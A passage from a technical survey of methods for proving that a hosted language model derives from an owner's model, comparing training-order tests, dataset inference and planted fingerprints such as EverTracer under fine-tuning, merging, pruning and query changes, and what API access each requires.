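| 6 | −2.30 | −2.39 | 0.09 |

The suspect's own log-likelihoods rank the six texts, from lowest to highest, 5, 1, 6, 3, 2 and 4. The squared differences from the training positions add up to 40, so the correlation is −0.14 and the suspect looks unrelated. The differences in the last column rank the texts 1, 3, 2, 5, 4 and 6, which reduces the sum of squared differences to 4 and raises the correlation to 0.89.

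### Why the shuffle gives exact p-values

If the suspect model is independent of the owner's training run, the figures in the last column would be the same however the owner had shuffled the texts. Each of the 720 possible orders was equally likely, and only 12 of them would give a correlation of 0.89 or more. The p-value, the probability of a correlation at least this strong by chance, is therefore 12/720, or about 1.7%.

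With more texts there are too many orders to list, but the owner can reshuffle the positions at random $m$ times and recalculate the correlation each time. If $\phi$ is the correlation for the true order and $\phi_j$ the correlation for the $j$-th reshuffle, the p-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[\phi_j\ge\phi]}{m+1}.$$

For an independent suspect, the true order is one more random order, so its correlation is equally likely to take any rank among the $m+1$ correlations. A p-value of 1% or less therefore occurs at most 1% of the time. This holds whatever the texts are about and however the suspect was built, as long as the owner shuffled the data.

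For very large samples, Kuditipudi and colleagues skip the reshuffling and convert the correlation into a p-value with a standard formula based on

$$t=\rho\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-\rho^2}}.$$

The correlations in the experiments were typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the p-value depends heavily on the number of texts. A correlation of 0.01 gives a p-value of about 0.0008 with 100,000 texts and about $10^{-23}$ with a million.

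The test should not flag another developer who trained on the same public dataset in a different order. That is harder to guarantee when an owner compares two models' outputs. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried an earlier output-based test on two versions of Pythia 1.4B that the developers had trained separately, one on the original dataset and one on a deduplicated copy. The two models' outputs were more alike than those of the original version and one of its true derivatives, and the test would have wrongly linked them with a p-value of about $10^{-5}$.

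A low p-value shows only that the suspect model depends on the owner's training order. The usual reason is that it inherited the owner's weights, but someone could also train a new model on the published data in the published order. The Pythia models of different sizes share a training order, so the test can't show which of them a suspect came from.

### Results on 41 derivatives

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 29 models derived from Pythia and 12 from OLMo, with between 1 and 12 billion parameters. Other people had made many of these models for their own purposes, by fine-tuning on instructions, training on human preferences, or averaging the weights of several versions. The abstract reports p-values of at most about $10^{-8}$ in all but six cases, but the detailed results contain seven exceptions.

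| Exceptions | p-values | Likely reason for the weaker result |
|---|---|---|
| Three derivatives of Pythia 1.4B | 0.03, 0.33, 0.64 | Fine-tuning badly raised the loss on pretraining text |
| Another derivative of Pythia 1.4B | $5\times10^{-6}$ | Small models memorize less |
| Two derivatives of OLMo 7B 0724 | $4\times10^{-6}$, $1.5\times10^{-5}$ | Only the order of the first pass through the data was available |
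| One derivative of OLMo 2 7B | $2\times10^{-7}$ | An extra round of fine-tuning on the finished chat model |

In each case, the trace was faint to begin with, old, or overwritten. Four of the seven results would still be strong evidence. The other three come from models whose loss on pretraining text had risen from about 3 per token to between 4.5 and 5.6, a perplexity of roughly 90 to 270 instead of 20. Kuditipudi and colleagues conclude that a host could escape detection this way only by making the model much worse. That is true for general text, but one of the three is a finance model, and a host with a specialized product may not care how well its model predicts text outside that specialty.

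False positives were no more common than expected by chance. Six models trained on neither Pythia order all had p-values above 0.1. The test also showed that the model published as Pythia 2.8B "deduped" was probably mislabeled. It showed no correlation with the order of the deduplicated data, but its p-value for the order of the original data was about $10^{-60}$.

### How many texts the owner needs

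In these tests, the owner's queries were 100,000 passages of 64 tokens for Pythia, a million for most OLMo models and five million for the OLMo versions with an incomplete record. These figures come from the appendix. The main text gives some of them in tokens instead of passages, which would make them far smaller, so the appendix is the safer guide for planning a test.

A good reference model greatly reduces the number of queries needed. With 20 million tokens of queries to the deduplicated Pythia 6.9B, the p-value was 0.21 without a reference. It fell to 0.008 with Llama 3 8B as the reference, 0.001 with a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, and $8\times10^{-20}$ with the other Pythia 6.9B. The best reference is therefore a model of similar size trained on nearly the same data in a different order. Training one for this purpose would roughly double the owner's costs, but the owner may already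 have a smaller model from the same family or one from an earlier training run.

The signal was also stronger for the openings of training examples than for passages from the middle, and stronger for texts from the most recent pass through the data than for those from earlier passes. For a given total number of tokens, the length of each passage made little difference.

If the host returns only text, the owner can estimate the probabilities by sending the opening of a training text, sampling the next token one or more times, and counting how often it matches the original. Using three million openings of 16 tokens, Kuditipudi and colleagues got a p-value of $1.6\times10^{-4}$ for OLMo 7B with one sample per opening and $5.6\times10^{-7}$ with four. With sixteen, it rose to $6.4\times10^{-6}$, so extra samples did not steadily improve the result. OLMo 7B is a base model, which continues whatever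 text it receives. A chat service might comment on the fragment instead, which would make the probabilities harder to estimate.

At OpenAI's May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini, a test with eight million passages of eight tokens would have cost about $179. This assumes seven separate requests per passage, or 56 million in all, which would take more than two months at ten requests a second. The queries are fragments of ordinary training text, so a perplexity filter is unlikely to stop them, but a host could easily notice the volume.

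### How the trace fades

The order in which a model saw its early training texts can remain detectable after much more training. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested Pythia 6.9B after 140,000 training steps, using only texts from the first 70,000. With 40,000 passages, the p-value was about $10^{-66}$. Smaller models gave weaker results.

The test needed more query tokens after longer training. When OLMo 7B had trained on another 544 billion tokens after its first pass through the data, 64 million tokens of queries gave a p-value below $10^{-10}$ for the order of that pass. For an OLMo 1.7 model that had trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens, 256 million tokens of queries gave a p-value only just below $10^{-4}$.

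The strength of the pattern also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining, during which the learning rate falls steadily to zero, with thousands of extra documents mixed in. Compared with similar documents left out of training, those inserted in the first 4,000 steps gained as much as 0.084 in log-likelihood per token but kept only 21% of that gain by the end of training. Documents inserted after step 20,000 gained 0.022 and kept 82%, so both groups ended with a gain of about 0.018.

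Forgetting and the falling learning rate had almost canceled each other out. An owner who tested only the order within such a phase might find very little, even in an unmodified copy. Kuditipudi and colleagues used the order from OLMo 2's main pretraining phase, which gave a clear signal. Banaei and colleagues also found that 89% of the average gain survived the full process of turning the base model into a chat model. This fits the strong results for fine-tuned derivatives.

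### When only generated text is available

A model's owner may suspect that a social media account is posting text from a copy of the model but have no way to query that copy. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried two approaches to this harder problem.

The owner can look for phrases that the suspect text shares with the training data. The owner builds an index of short token sequences, records the training steps at which each occurred, and counts the matches with the suspect text. If the text came from a derivative of the owner's model, more matches should come from later steps. This needs no further training, but it requires a lot of text. For an unmodified Pythia 6.9B checkpoint, the median p-value was 0.30 with 640,000 tokens, 0.025 with 1.28 million (about ten novels) and 0.002 with 6.4 million. After another 10,000 training steps, it was 0.044 even with 19.2 million tokens.

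The other approach needs far less text but much more computing. The owner goes back to a checkpoint from late in training and repeats the rest of the run several times, shuffling the remaining data differently each time. Text from a derivative should be more likely under the original model $\mu_0$ than under the retrained copies. If $\chi(\mu_0)$ is the text's log-likelihood under the original, and $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of its log-likelihoods under the copies, the score is

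$$z=\frac{\chi(\mu_0)-m}{s}.$$

With tiny models trained on children's stories, repeating the last 2% of training was enough for p-values below 0.001 from 320 tokens of text. But the test lost its power, even with 32,000 tokens, once the host had fine-tuned on 1% as many documents as the original training data contained.

In a more realistic trial, Kuditipudi and colleagues used three existing versions of OLMo 2 7B that differed only in the order of their last 50 billion training tokens. They generated 640 tokens with one version and used the other two for comparison, which gave a median p-value of 0.0014. This is much too small, because if the three models were interchangeable, the original would score highest a third of the time by chance. The calculation assumes a normal distribution and estimates its width from only two numbers. A t-distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in that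 estimate, would give a p-value of about 0.12. An owner would need many more retrained copies to make a convincing case from a few hundred tokens.

### Dataset inference and the private held-out set

An older approach also uses the owner's training data but ignores its order. *Dataset Inference* (2021) relies on the observation that a stolen model is more confident about the original model's training examples than about other examples of the same kind. The method was designed for classifiers. Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* that it could both flag independent models as stolen and miss stolen ones.

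*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to language models, mainly so that writers could find out whether a company had trained a model on their work. The tester needs a suspect set, which the model may have been trained on, and a held-out set from the same source, which it can't have been trained on. An author might use the published chapters of a book as the suspect set and the unpublished drafts as the held-out set.

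The tester divides both sets in half. For each text in the first halves, the tester computes 52 membership scores from the language model's probabilities, then fits a linear model to find which scores separate the two sets. The tester applies this linear model to the second halves and uses a t-test to check whether the suspect texts look more like training data than the other texts do. With 1,000 texts from each set, the method recognized the training data of Pythia 12B in all 20 parts of its dataset at a p-value threshold of 0.1. It raised no false alarms when the language model had been trained on neither set.

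Combining many texts makes this work. Banaei and colleagues could identify only 3.8% of documents that a model had seen once, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen ones. Yet 13 matched pairs of seen and unseen documents were enough to detect the training 80% of the time. For this they had an almost ideal reference model, identical to the tested one except for the inserted documents.

But the two sets must match closely. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 scientific papers that the model had never seen with posts from a question-and-answer site, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. The model had seen other papers from the same source, which made all such papers easier to predict. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) says that few creators keep a suitable held-out set and proposes generating one artificially,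 though artificial text may also differ from the original. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) notes that collecting more real text is not always possible, because the source may no longer exist.

The held-out set must also stay private, because a host that obtained it could train on it and remove the difference that the test measures. The owner therefore can't publish the evidence for others to check. The order test avoids this problem by comparing training texts only with one another. The two tests also support different claims. Dataset inference shows that a model trained on certain data, which suggests the model was stolen only if nobody else could have used that data.

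### The record the owner has to keep

To use the order test, an owner needs to know which texts the model saw and when. Most developers have this information, but few publish it, because of copyright disputes and competition. Outsiders can run the test on Pythia or OLMo, whose training data and order are public, but only the developer can run it on most other models. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose part of the record, such as the relative order of the Wikipedia articles, so that others could verify a claim.

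The training order also has to be truly random. Many developers train in phases and save their best data for last. Clean, well-written text is easier for any model to predict, so a test across phases could show a correlation with training order even for an unrelated model. The owner therefore has to compare texts within a single shuffled phase.

The test seems almost entirely unable to detect distillation. In pilot experiments that Potts describes, a student model trained on the original model's output showed a signal only when that output was enormous, possibly as large as the original training set. Potts also leaves open whether a host could hide the trace with little effort by editing the weights.

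## How the two kinds compare when the model is changed

Xu and colleagues compared EverTracer with three methods that look for a preset answer: Instructional Fingerprinting, Chain & Hash with natural questions, and ProFLingo. They fine-tuned, merged and pruned the models, and damaged the queries in a separate test.

All the invasive fingerprints were planted using LoRA with the same settings. ProFLingo needs no planting, but its published code covered only two of the four models, Llama 2 and Mistral. Instructional Fingerprinting had eight triggers in these tests and Chain & Hash had ten, so each lost trigger lowers their success rates by 12.5 and 10 percentage points, respectively. EverTracer had 100 passages, and its success rate was again measured with up to 5% false positives allowed.

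### Further fine-tuning

Xu and colleagues imitated a host by fine-tuning the fingerprinted models with LoRA. They used one pass through Alpaca's 52,000 examples, two passes through 6,000 ShareGPT conversations, and two passes through Dolly's 15,000 examples. Each cell in the table lists the results for Alpaca, ShareGPT and Dolly, in that order.

| Fingerprint | Falcon 7B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
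|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 50, 25, 50% | 0, 0, 0% | 100, 75, 100% | 0, 0, 0% |
| Chain & Hash | 0, 0, 0% | 0, 0, 0% | 0, 0, 0% | 0, 0, 0% |
| ProFLingo | not available | 100, 74, 74% | 65, 66, 77% | not available |
| EverTracer, AG News | 90, 72, 82% | 79, 76, 78% | 18, 32, 89% | 19, 19, 38% |
| EverTracer, XSum | 93, 93, 82% | 96, 98, 97% | 15, 94, 94% | 96, 96, 91% |
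| AUC, AG News | 0.98, 0.96, 0.97 | 0.96, 0.96, 0.96 | 0.87, 0.90, 0.98 | 0.79, 0.73, 0.90 |
| AUC, XSum | 0.98, 0.98, 0.96 | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.78, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.93, 0.96, 0.92 |

With XSum passages, EverTracer had a higher success rate than Instructional Fingerprinting in ten of the twelve combinations of model and fine-tuning dataset. The two exceptions were on Mistral, where Instructional Fingerprinting's garbled triggers did better after fine-tuning on two of the three datasets. After Mistral was fine-tuned on Alpaca, all eight triggers still worked, while EverTracer recognized only 15% or 18% of its passages and ProFLingo had a success rate of 65%. EverTracer's success rate never dropped to zero, while Chain & Hash's always did.

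Mistral had trained on its passages for only half as long as the other models, so it may have memorized them less well. This can't be the whole explanation, since it kept 89% or 94% of its passages after further training on Dolly. The amount of further training doesn't explain the AG News results, which were much worse after ShareGPT than after Dolly, although ShareGPT had fewer than half as many examples.

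On Llama 3, success rates depended heavily on the planted text, and were above 90% for XSum passages and below 40% for AG News passages. XSum articles are longer, so planting one could raise the probabilities of more tokens. That may make a passage easier to recognize after some of the effect has faded, but Xu and colleagues didn't test passages of different lengths from the same source. Before release, an owner could plant several kinds of text in test copies, fine-tune the copies, and check which passages can still be recognized.

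### How the triggers were planted

Instructional Fingerprinting lost every trigger on Llama 2 7B in this comparison. The method's original paper, *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, reported that every trigger survived on the same model after fine-tuning on a version of Alpaca, ShareGPT and Dolly. The simulated hosts in that paper trained more heavily, with three passes that adjusted all the weights. The triggers also survived every time when those hosts used LoRA or another parameter-efficient method instead. The host's training is therefore unlikely to explain the difference.

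How the triggers were planted probably matters more. Xu and colleagues used the Dialogue Template but planted the triggers with LoRA. The method's developers had achieved survival rates of 75% to 100% with full fine-tuning, and had already found that triggers planted with LoRA were easier to erase.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that LoRA may have weakened the triggers. However, their appendix compares the results with "around 40%" for full fine-tuning, which comes from the less persistent Simple Template. They call this figure consistent with their results for Falcon and Mistral, but Falcon's results average 42% and Mistral's average 92%.

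The 0% for Chain & Hash may also depend on how the fingerprint was planted, since most of its triggers survived training on Alpaca when Wu and colleagues planted them with full fine-tuning. The description of Chain & Hash in EverTracer's appendix doesn't mention the random padding, the varied system prompts or the second loss term that Chain & Hash's developers used to make it more robust.

Using LoRA throughout is reasonable, since EverTracer's passages had the same handicap and a single planting procedure makes it easier to attribute differences to the design of the fingerprint. But an owner who wants a fingerprint to last would use the planting method that best suits that kind. The comparison doesn't show how EverTracer would do against triggers planted by full fine-tuning, or whether full fine-tuning would make EverTracer more persistent.

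LoRA doesn't always produce weak triggers either. Mistral kept most or all of them here, and in *DNF* it kept all of them after two other rounds of fine-tuning. On Qwen2.5 7B, *KinGuard* reports survival rates of 12.5% after fine-tuning on Alpaca, 87.5% on ShareGPT and 37.5% on Dolly. All three papers share researchers, and the Llama results for the older methods in *KinGuard* repeat those in *EverTracer*, so only the Qwen figures add new evidence.

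### A rerun by another team

*The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares its own fingerprint, PROSE, which lies in the structure of a model's conclusions, with five earlier ones. The paper shares no authors with *EverTracer* and tests newer models, but like *EverTracer*, it uses LoRA to plant every fingerprint.

For Instructional Fingerprinting, the owner's complete test required at least one correct answer to eight triggers, and for Chain & Hash at least two out of ten. The table shows whether each test still identified Qwen2.5 3B after it was fine-tuned on four datasets, including OpenMathInstruct (mathematical problems) and WildChatFr (French conversations).

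| Fingerprint | Alpaca | OpenMathInstruct | Dolly | WildChatFr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | Lost | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Chain & Hash | Lost | Detected | Lost | Detected |
| Perinucleus | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| CTCC | Detected | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Statistical watermark | Lost | Lost | Detected | Lost |
| PROSE | Detected | Detected | Detected | Detected |

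Chain & Hash survived half of these changes, so the zeros it scored in the other comparison don't hold for every model and dataset. Garbled triggers still did somewhat better than natural questions, as the usual account of the trade-off predicts. CTCC is an exception because its triggers, which are readable contradictions between messages, outlasted the garbled ones.

The watermark did much worse than in the tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, who detected theirs after every modification in their main comparison. Sun and colleagues didn't repeat the original experiment exactly, since they planted the watermark with LoRA and made it appear in answers about mathematics instead of French. They also had an interest in showing that PROSE was better. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about any fingerprint that only its developers have tested, including EverTracer.

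### Merging

For the merging tests, Xu and colleagues combined a fingerprinted Mistral 7B with Mistral's own instruction-tuned version. EverTracer used AG News passages.

| Method and share of the fingerprinted model | Instructional Fingerprinting | Chain & Hash | ProFLingo | EverTracer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic, 90% | 100% | 90% | 88% | 100% |
| Task arithmetic, 50% | 87.5% | 0% | 54% | 87% |
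| Task arithmetic, 30% | 0% | 0% | 54% | 66% |
| Task arithmetic, 10% | 0% | 0% | 65% | 26% |
| TIES, 90% | 100% | 10% | 54% | 99% |
| TIES, 50% | 100% | 0% | 54% | 99% |
| TIES, 10% | 62.5% | 0% | 54% | 96% |

In merges made with task arithmetic, EverTracer and Instructional Fingerprinting performed almost equally when each model contributed half. Instructional Fingerprinting's garbled triggers no longer worked when the fingerprinted model's share was 30%, while EverTracer's signal faded more gradually. At a 10% share, EverTracer recognized 26% of the passages, with an AUC of 0.73.

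The merging method mattered more than the fingerprinted model's share. In task arithmetic, if planting changed the weights by $\Delta_F$ and instruction tuning changed them by $\Delta_D$, a merge with share $\alpha$ has the weights

$$\theta=\theta_0+\alpha\,\Delta_F+(1-\alpha)\,\Delta_D,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the original model. A share of 10% therefore leaves a tenth of the planted change.

After TIES has discarded the smaller changes, it chooses a direction, up or down, for every weight and takes a weighted average of the remaining changes that point in that direction. For weight $j$ this gives

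$$\bar\Delta_j=\frac{\sum_{i\in A_j}\alpha_i\,\Delta_{i,j}}{\sum_{i\in A_j}\alpha_i},$$

where $A_j$ is the set of models whose changes remain. If only the fingerprinted model remains in the set, its share cancels out.

Suppose planting raised a weight by 0.02 and instruction tuning barely changed it. At a 10% share, task arithmetic keeps only 0.002 of that increase, while TIES discards the small change from instruction tuning and keeps the full 0.02. Under TIES, the planted change is lost mainly where the other model has a large change in the opposite direction. This probably explains why EverTracer's success rate under TIES barely depends on the share. Chain & Hash kept only one of its ten triggers even at a 90% share, so removing small changes may have been enough to break it.

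ForgetMark shows the same contrast. Xu and colleagues report that its gap survived TIES completely at a 10% share, but that only 2% of the answers were still missing after task arithmetic. Their figures for the two older trigger methods are the same as those in *EverTracer*, so they aren't a second measurement.

ProFLingo's results need a different interpretation because it doesn't plant a fingerprint. Its prompts exploit traits of the original Mistral model, and the instruction-tuned version also descends from that model, so reducing the fingerprinted model's share of the merge doesn't reduce Mistral's contribution. ProFLingo could help show that the merged model came from Mistral, but not that it came from one particular fingerprinted copy.

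The tests covered one base model and one merging partner. *KinGuard* merged a fingerprinted Llama 2 with a model specialized in mathematics, and the Instructional Fingerprinting triggers disappeared quickly. The triggers' strong results on Mistral may not carry over to other models.

### Pruning

Pruning produced the clearest exception to the idea that unnatural triggers are more robust. Xu and colleagues pruned the fingerprinted Llama 2 in four ways. Random pruning removes parts chosen at random, L1 and L2 pruning remove parts with small weights, and Taylor pruning removes the parts with the smallest estimated effect on the loss. The perplexity column shows how well an unfingerprinted Llama 2 predicted a standard collection of text after the same pruning. Its perplexity before pruning was 48.

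| Pruning | Share removed | Perplexity | Instructional Fingerprinting | Chain & Hash | ProFLingo | EverTracer (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20% | 73 | 0% | 30% | 24% | 27% (0.84) |
| L1 | 5% | 99 | 0% | 30% | 4% | 13% (0.74) |
| L2 | 5% | 93 | 0% | 40% | 12% | 16% (0.74) |
| Taylor | 20% | 66 | 0% | 70% | 2% | 72% (0.95) |

Every garbled trigger failed, but three to seven of the ten natural questions still worked. EverTracer was about as successful as Chain & Hash under Taylor pruning and less successful under the other three pruning methods.

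EverTracer did best under Taylor pruning, which also harmed the model least. Taylor pruning is therefore the most realistic of the four methods for a host that wants to keep a useful model. It removed 20% of the model and raised perplexity by about a third, while L1 pruning removed only 5% and doubled perplexity.

The garbled triggers may have failed because this LoRA-planted fingerprint was unusually weak on Llama 2, where it didn't survive fine-tuning either. But Sun and colleagues found the same ranking on three other models with two other pruning methods. Both fingerprints survived when Sun and colleagues removed 20% of the weights. At 50%, Chain & Hash passed its test all six times, while Instructional Fingerprinting failed all six times even though it needed only one correct answer to pass.

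One possible reason is that the model's response to a natural question depends on many of the same weights as its handling of ordinary text. A pruning method designed to preserve performance on ordinary text would then also preserve much of the fingerprint. The response to a garbled string may depend on weights that seem unimportant because the model rarely uses them for ordinary text. If so, the same separation from ordinary text that protects garbled triggers from fine-tuning would make them easier to remove by pruning. This doesn't explain why garbled triggers fail under random pruning, though, and neither team tested the idea.

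### Damaged and reworded queries

A host can change the text the model receives instead of the model itself. Xu and colleagues randomly deleted 5% or 10% of the characters in each query and repeated every test ten times.

| Fingerprint | Llama 2, 5% deleted | Llama 2, 10% deleted | Llama 3, 5% deleted | Llama 3, 10% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 95% | 75% | 87.5% | 92.5% |
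| Chain & Hash | 82% | 68% | 36% | 28% |
| ProFLingo | 26% | 12% | not available | not available |
| EverTracer (AUC) | 49% (0.67) | 37% (0.47) | 95% (0.99) | 100% (1.00) |

EverTracer was barely affected on Llama 3 but did poorly on Llama 2. Xu and colleagues suggest that Llama 3, the stronger model, can still connect a damaged passage with the one it memorized, but they leave this explanation for future work. One of their Llama 2 results is also hard to explain.

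With 10% of the characters deleted, the test recognized 37% of the planted passages, but its AUC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Each recognized passage scored above at least 95% of the unseen ones, so together they contribute at least 0.35 to the AUC. That leaves at most 0.12 for the other 63% of planted passages, so on average they scored above at most about a fifth of the unseen ones. For both figures to be right, the deletions would have had to leave some passages easy to recognize and make most of the rest look less memorized than text the model had never seen.

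This could happen if T5 replaced some of the damaged words with intact ones when it made the variants. A variant might then be easier to predict than the passage, which would reverse the signal. But the same should happen to unseen passages if the researchers damaged those too.

The garbled triggers survived deletion better than the natural questions, perhaps because losing a few characters changes a random string very little. Rewording, which usually preserves a question's meaning but has none to preserve in a random string, reversed the ranking. When Sun and colleagues paraphrased the queries, or translated them into another language and back, Instructional Fingerprinting failed on all three of their models and Chain & Hash passed on all three.

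Rewording is also a more practical defense than deleting characters, because a host that deleted one character in twenty from every query would give its customers noticeably worse answers. The EverTracer paper doesn't test rewording, which could be a serious problem for a method that relies on the exact wording of each passage.

### The cost to the model's abilities

In most of these tests, EverTracer's passages damaged the models more than the triggers did. The table gives average scores on 16 tests of reasoning, science and language understanding.

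| Model | Before | Instructional Fingerprinting | Chain & Hash | EverTracer, AG News | EverTracer, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 0.535 | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.515 | 0.534 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.548 | 0.549 | 0.549 | 0.524 | 0.551 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.590 | 0.580 | 0.597 | 0.546 | 0.564 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.581 | 0.587 | 0.581 | 0.559 | 0.564 |

AG News passages lowered the average on every model, by 2 to 4.4 percentage points. Xu and colleagues call the effect of XSum negligible, which fits Falcon and Llama 2 better than Mistral and Llama 3, whose averages fell by 2.7 and 1.7 points.

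Even the small gain for Llama 2 with XSum is misleading, because it depends on one test. The score on WSC, which measures how well a model identifies what a pronoun refers to, rose from 0.365 to 0.625. The average over the other fifteen tests fell from 0.560 to 0.546.

Two of the averages for Instructional Fingerprinting also appear to be wrong. The sixteen scores for Mistral average 0.600 rather than 0.580, and those for Llama 2 average 0.541 rather than 0.549. If the Mistral average is corrected, both trigger methods slightly raised that model's score, while EverTracer lowered it with either kind of passage.

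The training data may explain part of the difference. Xu and colleagues planted the Instructional Fingerprinting triggers with 14 times as many ordinary conversations, which they think helped preserve the model's abilities. They trained EverTracer's models on the news passages alone. An owner could add ordinary instructions to EverTracer's training too, though this might weaken the fingerprint.

Xu and colleagues varied the number of texts and training passes on Falcon. With 5,000 AG News texts and 10 passes, or 2,500 texts and 20 passes, the model matched or exceeded its original average score. They didn't repeat this on Mistral, where it would have been more informative. Mistral's average score fell the most despite its shorter training, and it lost most of its fingerprint after fine-tuning on Alpaca. Longer training might make the fingerprint last, but it might also lower the score further.

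### Deliberate removal

A host that suspects a planted memory can also try to erase it, but Xu and colleagues say that nobody had systematically studied such attacks on memorized fingerprints. They also didn't know whether EverTracer would survive MEraser.

The evidence for EverTracer's robustness still comes from its developers, because later comparisons haven't tested it. Sun and colleagues cite EverTracer but didn't include it in their experiments, and Yang and colleagues compared their probability-based method only with fingerprints that don't have to be planted.

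Whether fingerprints survive distillation is also an open question. Sun and colleagues trained new models on 1,000 answers from each fingerprinted model, and none of the five older fingerprints carried over. EverTracer's probably wouldn't either, unless the answers happened to include the planted passages, because a model can't memorize the exact wording of a text it has never seen.

If the owner uses public text, EverTracer has the same weakness as dataset inference with a leaked held-out set. A host could fine-tune the model on all of AG News, including the passages the owner had held out as unseen. The owner could prevent this by planting unpublished text.

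*KinGuard* also uses private text, but it looks for the memory in the model's output. The researchers wrote more than 300 short accounts of six fictional people from two families and trained the model on them for 300 epochs. To test a suspect model, the owner gives it the first half of each account and measures how closely its continuation matches the second half. The paper reports the result as a "fingerprint success rate", which is actually an AUC. After fine-tuning, it was 0.62 to 0.98 on Llama 2, 0.73 to 0.81 on Llama 3 and 0.92 to 1.00 on Qwen2.5. A Llama 2 model without the fingerprint scored 0.55, so the lowest result is close to no detection.

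EverTracer's AUC on Llama 2 was at least 0.96 after fine-tuning on the same three datasets. In another version of the *KinGuard* experiment, the researchers planted AG News and XSum texts, again checked only the output, and got an AUC of 0.68. The two experiments differed in training and number of passages, but the gap suggests that a memory can remain clearly detectable in a model's probabilities even when it hardly affects the text the model writes.

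Drawing the passages from private text protects them only until the owner first uses them. A host that kept its logs could then find the passages and train the model to make them less likely. ForgetMark's results suggest that such unlearning need not harm the model much. But the host would have to stop before the passages became much less likely than comparable unseen text, because the owner could treat that gap as a fingerprint too.

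## What the owner must be able to see, and what the evidence proves

The owner can detect a planted passage only from the model's output probabilities, which many hosts' services don't return. The passage may therefore be useless in a dispute even if it survives every change the host makes to the model. Triggers have an advantage here because their answers appear in ordinary text.

| Method | What the owner sends | What the service has to return |
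|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting (without the adapter), Chain & Hash, CTCC, DNF | Triggers | Text |
| French watermark | 1,000 questions in French | Text |
| ForgetMark | 100 questions | Text, or the probabilities of the old answers |
| EverTracer | 1,100 texts for the fingerprint, plus unseen passages and their variants | The probability of every token in those texts |
| Training-order test | 100,000 or more training texts | The same, or enough sampled tokens to estimate it |

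### Which services return probabilities

Xu and colleagues write that many commercial and research APIs provide the token probabilities EverTracer needs. In late 2026, companies that host open models are more likely to provide them than the largest AI companies are. EverTracer and the training-order test need probabilities for input tokens, which the user sends, so a service that returns them only for output tokens, which the model writes, is not enough.

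OpenAI's main chat interface returns probabilities only for output tokens, with up to 20 alternatives at each position, according to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*. Some models don't return even these. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove any request for probabilities unless they switch reasoning off, which they can do with GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. An older interface still has an "echo" option, which repeats the user's text in the reply, but OpenAI's *Create completion* lists only three old models for it.

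Anthropic has an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the interface silently ignores most options it doesn't support, and the field for probabilities is always empty. An owner who asked for probabilities would get an ordinary reply with no error message.

Google seems to have withdrawn token probabilities from its newer models after introducing the feature. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced that Google's Vertex AI service would return probabilities for each chosen token and its top alternatives. A developer later reported in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that the feature had stopped working that day on two Gemini 3 models. J_Kvt reported the same problem in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, although Gemini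 2.5 Flash still returned probabilities. An owner who finds a suspect service that returns probabilities should therefore run the test and save the results promptly.

EverTracer and the training-order test require probabilities for input tokens. Together AI, which hosts open models, returns these when a user combines "echo" with a request for probabilities. Its chat interface covers only output tokens, according to Together AI's *Log probabilities*. DeepInfra, another host of open models, also describes probabilities for output tokens in its *Log Probabilities*.

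These companies shape what customers expect, so a host with a stolen model could offer a chat interface without probabilities and nobody would find that suspicious.

### Why output probabilities may not be enough

If a service returns probabilities only for output tokens, the owner can still score a news passage one token at a time. The owner sends the opening words, asks for one more token, and looks up the probability of the token that comes next in the passage. The owner then adds that token to the opening and repeats. A passage of 50 tokens takes about 50 requests, so EverTracer's 1,100 texts would take about 55,000, not counting any unseen passages.

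The list of 20 alternatives causes another problem when it omits the real next token, because the owner then knows only that the token's probability is no higher than that of the last one listed. If that limit is 0.001, the missing token could have a probability of 0.0009 or of one in a billion, which correspond to log-likelihoods of about −7 and −21. In a 50-token passage, this one gap could shift the average log-likelihood per token by 0.27. EverTracer's test depends on measuring how unlikely the replacement words in its altered passages are, but those passages probably have the most gaps, because the replacement words often don't fit the context.

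An option called logit bias can fill some of the gaps. OpenAI describes it as a number between −100 and 100 that the service adds to a token's score before choosing the next token. The owner can raise the bias on the wanted token $y$ until the model picks it over its favorite, $r$. With greedy decoding, this happens when the bias reaches

$$b=\log\frac{p_r}{p_y}.$$

If the service reports the favorite's probability $p_r$, the owner can calculate $p_y$. The owner can find a bias between 0 and 100 to within 0.1 in ten requests by halving the range each time. But this adds ten requests for every missing token, and a host can switch the option off.

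### Missing and false probabilities

A host that expects a test can also return false probabilities. It might add noise to them, or report those of an unrelated model while using the stolen one to generate replies. An owner can catch crude cases by sending the same prompt many times with ordinary sampling. If the service reports a 50% probability for a first token but 80 of 100 replies start with that token, the reported probability doesn't match the model generating the replies.

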